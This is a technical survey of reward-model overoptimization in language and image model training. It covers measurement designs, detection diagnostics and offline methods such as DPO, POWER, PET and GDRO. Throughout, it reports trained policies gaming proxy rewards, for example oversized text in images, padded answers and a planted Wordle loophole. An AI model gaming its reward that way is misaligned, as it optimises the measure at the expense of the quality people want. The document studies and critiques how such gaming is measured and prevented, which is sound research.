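Asking people to judge outputs throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons, optimised policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold reward during optimisation. The gold reward was the true reward by construction, because the proxies were trained only on the gold model's labels.

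They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d$ as the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

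Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss ($\beta$ is not the penalty weight in the earlier formulas). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the RL curve peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$. The gold reward falls back to its starting level at $e\,d^*$, when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived, and the RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails near the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave a higher gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

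This design cannot reveal errors in the gold model. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is the mismatch between labels and what people want. They add that correlated reward models might make the synthetic setting unrepresentative.

Later work kept the rise-and-fall curve and the practice of withholding a scorer from training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates as the gold reward. The formula fits with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. "Gold" has a weaker meaning there, since GPT-4's judgments only approximate true quality.

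### Comparing runs at equal drift or equal proxy reward

A plot of gold reward against training steps conflates how fast a policy changes with the direction in which it changes. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence from the initial policy removes the effect of speed.

With invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, gold reward on the RL curve peaks at 1.36 when the KL is 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats. Suppose that after 1,000 updates a plain run has reached 30 nats and a gold reward of 0.82, while an anchored run has reached 7.4 nats and 1.36. The anchored run's gold reward is 0.54 higher, but if both runs follow the same curve, the plain run also had a gold reward of 1.36 when it passed 7.4 nats, and the experimenter could have stopped it there. A useful anchor has to give more gold reward at the same KL.

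Gao and colleagues found that changing the weight of the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be very sensitive to hyperparameters. Still, the better win rate that Fu and colleagues obtained with a stronger penalty could have the same cause, since a run that drifts less is in effect stopped earlier.

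KL divergence from the initial policy is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of method. Best-of-$n$ with $n=60{,}000$ reaches only 10 nats, whereas RL uses far more KL both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. A change unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. For instance, a loss on dataset samples may add KL by pulling the policy towards the dataset's style, which has nothing to do with exploits. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

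The usual alternative is to compare policies at equal proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-$n$ and RL looked much more alike, although RL started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

Comparing runs at equal KL and at equal proxy reward can lead to different conclusions, even about the KL penalty. At equal KL, the penalised runs had the same gold reward as the others but a higher proxy reward. A penalised run therefore reaches a given proxy reward at a lower KL, which means less gold reward before the peak in gold reward and more after it. The same penalty can look useless at equal KL and either harmful or helpful at equal proxy reward, so both comparisons are worth reporting.

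### Held-out scorers

Image researchers usually don't have the model that labelled the training data, so they use other reward models as the gold model. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. The proxy score rose while the gold score steadily fell, and the images lost detail and diversity and matched the prompt less closely. With their modified clipping rule, the gold score stayed stable and the proxy score reached a comparable level.

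According to the supplement to the CVPR 2026 version of *GRPO-Guard*, the final gold score combines three scorers of image quality: HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. The researchers trained on three rewards: GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects; a check of rendered text; and PickScore, a learned model of human preference. During the GenEval and text runs, they also monitored PickScore as a gold score.

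Held-out scorers can miss the same flaws as the proxy. The supplement reports relatively minor hacking when PickScore is the proxy. PickScore may be hard to exploit, or the held-out scorers may overrate the same pictures. The supplement has human votes only for the other two tasks, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The composite score also uses PickScore's validation prompts, so it would not reflect damage confined to prompts about text or object counts.

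### Human votes and judge models

Human raters can notice faults that no scorer penalises. They should vote blind, without knowing which method made which output. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 people to choose among pictures made for 20 prompts by the untrained model, two Flow-GRPO checkpoints and a model trained with the paper's own offline method. The training reward was the score from a program that reads the text in a picture.

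Between the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints, that score rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Raters judged the trained models tied on text accuracy 83% of the time. On general quality, the earlier checkpoint won 18% of votes and the later one 8%, against 33% for the untrained model. The letters had grown very large, which made them easier for the program to read and crowded out the rest of the picture. The score therefore rose by 0.08 with almost no improvement in accuracy that people could see, while quality fell a lot.

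Votes are noisy. The *GRPO-Guard* supplement uses 100 pairs, and if a method wins 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 70%. The GDRO study has 420 votes per question, but they cover only 20 sets of pictures, so the effective sample is smaller than 420. Raters who vote on single outputs, a format Ye and colleagues also used for DDRL, may not notice that a policy produces nearly the same picture every time. Raters can also prefer an answer that only looks right.

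Using a language model as the judge is cheaper. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses twice, swapping the order to reduce its bias towards one position. They also had it label hacked responses using a list of known faults: excessive caution, off-topic answers, and wordy or repetitive text. Such a list is useful for counting familiar exploits but may not help with new ones.

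### Exact answers and known loopholes

Answers to mathematics problems can be scored without a judge when the correct answers are known. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against the average of three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The checking program reads the number after a fixed marker, so measured accuracy can fall because the policy has stopped printing the marker, even if it still solves the problems. Responses can also become padded or obscure without any loss of accuracy.

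*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, shows that tracking only the share of solved games can miss reward hacking. In Wordle, a player guesses a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The proxy gave more reward for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true reward was higher for faster solutions. One policy raised its proxy reward from 0.390 to 0.527 and its share of solved games from 53.0% to 64.5%, but it solved many games late, and its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

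Because the author designed this flaw, the reward from exploiting it could be calculated. In an environment with a planted loophole, a script can also count the percentage of rollouts that use it. That percentage leaves out exploits nobody planted, and a rate of zero may mean only that the loophole offered too little extra reward. In the Wordle setup, averaging the proxy over turns gave the exploit only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than normal play. Switching to a sum raised the difference to about 1.2, but even then GRPO did not produce a policy that was still hacking at the end.

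One of the runs did hack for a while. Its games grew to an average of 6 turns at around the 80th training group, then shrank to 3.75 by the 100th. The final checkpoint gave no sign of it. (The author eventually made the hacked policies by training the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles.)

### The Goodhart gap and its area

It is tempting to condense proxy and true reward into one number. For the average reward $\bar r(t)$ at step $t$, Sahoo and colleagues define

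$$\tilde r(t)=\frac{\bar r(t)}{|\bar r(0)|+\varepsilon},\qquad G(t)=\tilde r_{\text{proxy}}(t)-\tilde r_{\text{true}}(t),\qquad \text{AUGC}=\int_0^T\max(G(t),0)\,dt$$

$G$ is the Goodhart gap, AUGC is the area under its positive part, and $\varepsilon$ is about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, there to prevent division by zero.

A reward model fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. Adding a constant to all its scores changes neither its predictions nor the GRPO advantages, but changes the Goodhart gap. In this invented example, accuracy rises from 50% to 55% and the proxy reward rises by 0.5 in every row, and only the constant differs.

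| Proxy reward at the start | Proxy reward at the end | Goodhart gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 49.9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | about 4.2 million |
| −0.50 | 0 | −1.1 |

The policy is identical in every row. In one of Sahoo and colleagues' runs, the gap swings to about −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy was at or near zero. A rise in accuracy from zero in the first evaluation to 36% later would produce roughly that figure, even though the policy would have improved. The paper also takes a negative gap to mean that the proxy overestimates performance, but by its own definition a negative gap means that the normalised proxy reward is below the normalised accuracy.

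Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by shifting each reward model so that the initial policy averages zero, and by dividing the gold reward by its standard deviation. (With the proxy shifted this way, the Goodhart gap would divide by $\varepsilon$ alone.)

Even a well-scaled gap can keep widening while the outputs get better. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for high proxy reward raises the true reward by half as much as the proxy. A fall in true reward is much stronger evidence of exploitation, and Gao and colleagues attribute the falls they saw mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution. Another drawback of AUGC is that it accumulates over time, so a policy that learns slowly gets a smaller area over a fixed number of steps.

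### GDRO's corrected score

Wang, Chen and colleagues combine the training reward $r$ with a held-out quality score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2$$

For text rendering, $\hat u$ is the average of UnifiedReward's scores for alignment with the prompt, coherence and style, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For GenEval, $\hat u$ averages only coherence and style, because those prompts describe little besides the objects and the alignment score rises as hacking gets worse. The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw.

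The formula subtracts 3 because $\hat u$ mostly lies between 3 and 4, and the choice of constant can change which checkpoint scores higher. In the text task, Flow-GRPO had a training reward of $r=0.871$ and $\hat u=3.400$ at step 160, and $r=0.954$ and $\hat u=3.295$ at step 400. The corrected score falls from 0.548 to 0.481, in agreement with the voters' view of quality. If the formula subtracted 2 instead, the score would rise from 1.42 to 1.44. Even when the formula subtracts 3, the later checkpoint scores higher than the untrained model's 0.449, although voters strongly preferred the untrained model's pictures on quality. If $\hat u$ fell below 3, a higher training reward would lower the score.

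Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot measure the degree of hacking precisely. Their comparisons at nearly equal $r$ are more convincing, because the corrected score then simply ranks methods by $\hat u$.

### Detecting hacking without a true reward

Some methods look for signs of hacking in the outputs' distribution. Miao and colleagues train a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a vector $s$ that keeps mainly the information relevant to preferences. From the responses of the model before RL, they estimate a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new response:

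$$D^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

If the original vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. A response counts as an outlier when the probability of a distance at least that large is below a threshold such as 1%. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses that are outliers. In training runs on four language models, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked were consistently among the outliers.

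The test detects unusual responses, so it might also flag a policy that found a better kind of answer. The pattern did not hold reliably in the latent space of a standard reward model, so a developer can't apply the test to just any reward model. Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty, so a low MOP in those runs shows only that the penalty reduced the distance. Evidence that the responses improved has to come from the GPT-4 comparisons.

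The Wordle testbed was built to test another warning sign. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's average reward from an old policy's logs, using importance weights. When the policies differ too much, a few logged games receive nearly all the weight. The effective sample size (ESS) measures the fraction of games that effectively contribute to the estimate. The author logged 2,000 games from a well-behaved policy that made 15% of its moves at random, and set an ESS of 0.05 as the minimum for a reliable estimate. The author also measured the share of the new policy's moves that the old policy made only through random exploration.

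| Policy | ESS | Moves at the exploration floor | Direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 0.64 | 5% | About as good |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, not hacked | 0.48 | 2% | Little change |
| Real improvement | 0.03 | 1% | Much better |
| Degraded | 0.12 | 12% | Worse on proxy and truth |
| Three hacked policies | 0.00 | 15–16% | Proxy up, truth down |

ESS flagged every hacked policy, but it also flagged the policy that had really improved and missed the degraded one. A second comparison paired a hacked policy with a harmless one whose importance weights had similar variance. ESS distinguished the two, but none of the six diagnostics met the preset criterion for responding to hacking rather than to distance. The floor share did better across the table, but that result comes from one small model, one seed and one flawed proxy, and a policy that hacked through ordinary-looking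 moves could escape detection. Either measure could help a developer decide which checkpoints to examine first.

### A checklist for experiments on anchors

- The measure of true quality should be independent of both the reward model and the anchor. A distance that training penalises fails this test, and a held-out scorer trained on similar judgements passes it only in part.
- Experimenters should compare runs at equal drift, equal proxy reward or, better, both, rather than after the same number of updates.
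- Several seeds are necessary, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three. The Wordle author first certified one policy as hacked after its true reward fell by 0.051. Two repeats with a less noisy evaluation gave −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result.
- Training has to last until the unanchored baseline hacks, with evaluations along the way. If the baseline's true reward never suffers, there was nothing for the anchor to prevent.
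- The anchored run should beat the baseline's best early checkpoint as well as its last one. Experimenters should choose that checkpoint on one set of prompts and make the comparison on another, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually too good.

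## Experiments that train on a fixed dataset

Training on a fixed dataset breaks the feedback loop of online training, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking. We can see why from the loss function of DPO, the best-known offline method.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

DPO needs a set of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. It minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

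Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training. The loss falls as the logarithm for the preferred response increases relative to the one for the rejected response. Each update pushes the first logarithm up and the second down, less strongly as the gap between them grows.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose two summaries of an article each start with a probability of 2%, and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.49. Almost 3% of the probability has moved to summaries that no rater compared and, as in the earlier three-response example, the loss doesn't determine which ones. If the preferred summaries in the dataset were usually the longer ones, the displaced probability may well go to summaries longer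 than any in the dataset.

In DPO, the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the proxy. If an output's implicit reward is too high, then by definition the policy has learned to produce that output too often. An error in the reward is therefore also an error in the policy, and no rollouts are needed for one to lead to the other.

### Decline within a single pass through the data

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues looked for the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had found in online training. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. Besides DPO, they tried IPO, which aims for a fixed margin and penalises any overshoot, and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the margin is large enough.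 They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a weak KL constraint usually peaked after a quarter of the data. The decline began during the first pass, so repeated training on the same comparisons can't explain it. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. These models were small even by 2024 standards, and the experiments don't show whether the improvement with size continues.

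Developers who use DPO would have trouble telling when the win rate peaks. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses. The loss didn't predict the win rate any better. Developers therefore need an outside judge to pick a checkpoint, as they do in online training.

Length was one of the exploits. The researchers measured how well the length of a generated summary predicted its implicit reward, and found the strongest link in the weakest models and under the tightest KL constraints. They attribute this to models relying on simple features when they have little capacity or are tightly constrained. Adding a length penalty changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate, so length can't have been the only problem.

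The same runs are relevant to the dispute, described earlier, about why DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses. The reference model has usually already been trained to imitate those responses, so their average log-ratio is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose and then fell as this drop in probability grew. A moderate drop is therefore part of normal learning and not by itself a sign of hacking.

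### Errors from sparse comparisons

Some of the errors that DPO learns come from chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose true reward is one point lower than the alternative's still wins 27% of their comparisons. If a 600-word summary appears in the dataset only once and happens to win, no other comparison counts against it, and DPO's loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin between the two responses becomes.

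Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, call this Type I reward hacking, where a poor response with little data looks better than it is. In Type II, a good response with little data looks worse than it is, and training makes a model that already produced it stop doing so. They construct problems of each type, with three possible responses, in which DPO, IPO and several related methods fail. In the Type I problem, with rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available one with a probability of at least 10%, for any number of comparisons from two upwards. χPO also fails there for $\beta$ up to 1/3. Its guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes that the compared responses come from the initial model, and here they don't.

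Both types are sampling errors, and enough comparisons of the same pair would correct them. More data would not correct a preference for long answers that raters share, because the new comparisons would reflect it too.

Their remedy for Type I, called POWER, begins with the same contest as the one in RPO, in which an adversary picks the least favourable reward model that still fits the comparisons. Instead of penalizing KL divergence from a reference model, POWER rewards weighted entropy, $-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r=\beta w(\log\pi+1)$ plus a constant. With weights of $w(y)=1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response, training maximises

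$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y^+)+1}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi(y^-)+1}{|y^-|}\right]\right)\right]+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|}\right]$$

The objective no longer includes the reference model, so the remaining anchor is the second term, a supervised loss on the preferred responses. This term is enough in the Type I problem, where any $\eta$ above about 0.005 leads to the best available policy with 1,000 comparisons. In the Type II problem, POWER still fails, by more than 0.2.

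For Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian let the preference labels change during training. Each label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the raters, and drifts towards the value at which the pair's gradient is zero for the current policy. Suppose response A beat response B in 80% of their comparisons and the initial model ranks them equally. The label then drifts from 1 towards 0.5. If the pair comes up often, the policy reaches the raters' 80% preference before the label has drifted far. If it comes up rarely, the label reaches 0.5 while the policy has hardly moved, so the policy stays close to the initial model's ranking. The drift rate determines how often a pair must come up for the policy to learn the raters' preference. The combined method is called POWER-DL.

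They tested it on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, using about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the "base" setting, other models wrote the compared responses. In the "instruct" setting, the initial model wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst to compare. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

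| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

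POWER-DL comes first in all four columns, but on Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, χPO beat it by 35.8 to 34.8 in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting. It is unclear how much of POWER-DL's gain comes from less hacking. SimPO, which also divides log-probabilities by length and has no reference model but lacks the supervised term, achieves more than half of POWER-DL's 13-point gain over DPO in the first column. Rashidinejad and Tian do report that DPO and SimPO sometimes lost a good deal of accuracy on mathematics problems while POWER-DL kept or improved it. But whether DPO's policies had peaked and then declined, or would have matched POWER-DL if training had stopped earlier, can't be determined from final win rates.

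The results in the χPO row fit the theory rather well. χPO did as well as DPO or slightly better when the data came from the initial model, as its theorem requires, but much worse when the data came from other models. However, there were only four settings, and χPO may have needed different tuning in the base settings.

### Putting the pessimism into the reward model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds pessimism into the reward model, rather than into the policy's loss as POWER does, and then optimises the policy without anchoring it to a reference policy. Only the comparisons are fixed. The policy still generates rollouts, so the usual feedback loop is present, and the method has to work by making exploits unrewarding.

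The method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }64}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]+\lambda L(r)$$

Here $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, with weight $\lambda=10$. At each step, a base policy writes 64 summaries of an article, and the method selects the one that the current reward model scores highest. Fine-tuning lowers this summary's score relative to that of a summary from a reference policy, while the loss on the comparisons raises it again if raters preferred summaries of that kind. If the selected summary repeats one sentence forty times, no comparison supports a high score, so its score drops. Adversarial training like this is often unstable because the adversary must be retrained whenever the reward model changes. Best-of-64 sampling avoids this retraining because picking the highest-scoring summary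 is already optimal among best-of-64 policies.

Xu and colleagues used Pythia models with 1 billion parameters for both roles and trained the policies with PPO on the Reddit summarisation task. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters judged the results against summaries written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
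| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO against the ordinary reward model lowered the policy's win rate from 25.6% to 7.2%. The pessimistic reward model prevented that collapse, even though the policy reached a KL divergence of more than 100 nats from its starting point. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence need not mean hacking, and that comparing runs only at equal KL can mislead. However, PET beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, so its main benefit on this task was making the penalty unnecessary.

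The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews so that they sound positive. The same classifier labelled the comparisons and scored the final policies, so it was the true reward by definition, as in Gao and colleagues' design. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

The robustness at 114 nats is a little surprising, because PET corrects the reward model only on outputs that best-of-64 sampling can find, and such sampling moves at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it draws on ($\log 64-63/64$). Beyond that distance, the protection depended on how the pessimism generalised. The paper's theorem also covers only best-of-$n$ policies, not ones trained with PPO. It would be useful to test whether the protection holds for larger policies, which may find exploits that a small base model never writes in 64 attempts.

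Xu and colleagues also ran DPO with a supervised loss, the RPO method whose guarantee Huang and colleagues dispute. It won 34.0% of comparisons on the summarisation task, against 38.8% for plain DPO, and it also did worse on the film reviews (93.5 against 95.0). Across these two tasks and the four settings of Rashidinejad and Tian, the supervised loss improved the result only once, so it looks weak as a general improvement to DPO. Neither group tracked hacking during training, however, so the loss may still have reduced hacking while slowing learning.

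### Offline training of image models

Offline training also saves time for image models, because generating pictures takes up most of an online run. GDRO, the method of Wang and colleagues whose user study appeared in the previous section, uses pictures that are all generated by the initial model, FLUX.1, and scored before training starts. There are 16 pictures for each of 19,653 text-rendering prompts and 16 for each of 50,000 prompts about objects and their positions.

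To use these scores, GDRO needs an implicit reward for a picture. A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a finished picture, so GDRO adds noise to the picture and compares how accurately the policy and the reference model remove it. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the policy's reduction in squared error relative to the reference model. This works at any noise level and doesn't require generating any pictures.

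The trainer then takes a group of six pictures made for the same prompt and turns their scores into target shares with a softmax at temperature 0.05. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 in a group of three give targets of 71%, 26% and 4%. A cross-entropy loss pushes the shares computed from the implicit rewards towards these targets. The trainer then sets the top picture aside and repeats the step with the rest until only one is left. With groups of two and a temperature near zero, the method reduces to DPO.

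With GDRO, Wang and colleagues saw the same drop in probability that DPO causes in language models. The worst image in each group became less likely, as intended, but so did the best one, and image quality suffered. They added a supervised loss on the best image to keep its probability from falling. GDRO therefore anchors the model to samples both by training on a fixed dataset and by imitating the best image in each group.

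GDRO produced better pictures than Flow-GRPO, the online method, at nearly equal training reward. When both scored about 0.87 on text rendering, GDRO's pictures won 34% of the votes on general quality. This was nearly twice Flow-GRPO's share and about the same as the untrained model's, so GDRO had improved its text rendering with no visible loss of quality. On the object task, both methods reached 0.85, and the average of the held-out scores for coherence and style fell from 3.43 to 3.37 under GDRO and to 3.32 under Flow-GRPO. GDRO also needed 30 GPU hours instead of 60 on the text task, and 68 instead of 250 on the object task.

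In the user study, human judges compared pictures from models with equal proxy reward, which few studies of anchors do. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline data, because Flow-GRPO has to add randomness to the sampler, which may itself degrade pictures, and unlike GDRO it has no imitation term for the best picture. The study also didn't include a GDRO model trained to 0.95, the score at which Flow-GRPO's pictures were worst.

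Other runs in the same study show that a fixed dataset is not enough to prevent reward hacking. In the DPO version of the object task, the training score kept rising while the corrected score fell below that of the untrained model and some pictures began to disintegrate. GDRO also hacked the text score when Wang and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 12 to 6. The score rose to about 0.85 within 100 steps, and the corrected score soon dropped. On the object task, a $\beta$ of 6 worked better than 12, but 4 led to collapse. The researchers acknowledge that GDRO cannot fully prevent reward hacking.

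*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares training on offline pictures with training on fresh ones, using the same loss. The loss trains a diffusion model so that, for any two pictures generated from the same prompt, the difference in log-ratio to the reference model equals the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. A model that achieves this for every pair is the KL-regularised optimum $\pi_\beta$. The offline version drew 51,200 pictures from Stable Diffusion before training. The online version drew 512 pictures from the latest policy in each of 100 rounds, so both used the same number of reward queries and updates.

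Online training reached offline training's final score after about ten rounds, or a tenth of the queries, and kept improving. Deng and colleagues found this with both reward models they tried, HPSv2 and PickScore. They attribute it to coverage, since pictures from the initial model provide little information about the kinds of picture a better policy would produce.

Offline training therefore reached a much lower proxy reward. Some of the difference was presumably real quality and some may have come from exploits, but the experiment can't separate them because it reports only scores from the reward model used in training. The paper does show a clear case of hacking in a different comparison, which used a scorer of visual appeal that ignores the prompt. An online method with no KL penalty ended up making much the same picture for every animal requested, while online PRDP, with its penalty,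 still drew the right animals.

### When online training follows

Developers can also train a policy offline first and then continue online, hoping that a policy that starts close to well-supported behaviour will be slower to find exploits. In robot control, where the reward is not a learned model of human judgement, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found in *ANCHOR* that keeping the conservatism of offline training could limit final performance, while dropping the offline data could cause an early collapse.

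For language models, *Pessimism's Paradox*, the June 2026 paper by Sahoo and colleagues, makes a stronger claim: the more conservative the offline stage, the worse the hacking in the online stage. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value holds the policy closer to the reference model. Each checkpoint then went through online training on GSM8K against the three averaged reward models, and the area under the Goodhart gap (AUGC) rose with $\beta$:

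| DPO strength $\beta$ | AUGC | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The proposed explanation is that conservative DPO lowers the policy's entropy, so its answers become less varied and are ones the reward models score unreliably. Online training would then exploit the reward models' errors.

The statistical evidence is weak because the paper covers three settings and reports no repeated seeds. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so a perfectly increasing order occurs by chance one time in six, and the reported significance below 0.05 isn't possible. Sahoo and colleagues also fit a power law with three free parameters to the three points and derive a "safe" limit of $\beta=1.082$ from it. They concede that such a fit is exact by construction, so the limit has no independent support.

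The AUGC values may not be on the same scale. The Goodhart gap was negative for most of the training, and AUGC ignores negative values, so it reflects a minority of the measurements. In the $\beta=0.310$ run, the gap fell to −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. If so, AUGC ignores every evaluation in that run with a correct answer, and the low value of 31.1 could be a result of the normalisation. The claim would then depend on only two runs, with AUGC values of 43.0 and 145.8.

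The measurements also don't fit the proposed mechanism. Entropy before online training was nearly the same at every setting, between 0.81 and 0.82. The paper defines this entropy as an average over the words of the questions, so it may not reflect how varied the answers are. During online training, the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly, whereas the proposed mechanism predicts a collapse. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other policies, with a cosine distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175 at the lowest $\beta$. The paper reports this but still concludes that conservative training pushes responses out of the distribution of that data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with $\beta$, but most of the increase came between the two lower settings, where AUGC hardly changed.

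There is a mathematical problem as well. The main text states that entropy never rises with $\beta$, and the proof in the appendix concludes that it never falls. Neither is true in general. For the optimal policy $\pi_\beta$ with a fixed reward $r$, the derivative is

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\beta}+\operatorname{Cov}(r,\log\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

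with both terms taken over $\pi_\beta$. The appendix omits the covariance, which vanishes if the reference model is uniform. Entropy falls with $\beta$, as the explanation requires, only if the reference model tends to give high-reward responses a low enough probability. That can happen, but someone would have to check it for the model and data in question.

The most serious flaw is that the online stage has its own penalty for moving away from the DPO checkpoint, with a weight proportional to the same $\beta$. The DPO strength and the penalty weight were therefore both 7.7 times as large in the most conservative run as in the least conservative one. A strong penalty could by itself keep accuracy from rising and so widen the gap, without any exploit. The experiment can't separate the effects of the offline stage, the online penalty and noise.

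Still, the suspicion behind the paper is reasonable. DPO doesn't repair the reward model that the online stage will use, and a policy that begins in a safe place can leave it. The formula for the optimum even suggests a way for the paradox to occur that doesn't involve entropy. If the online stage uses an ordinary KL penalty with weight $b$ and takes the DPO checkpoint as its reference, the final optimum is

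$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{DPO}}}{\beta}+\frac{\hat r}{b}\right)$$

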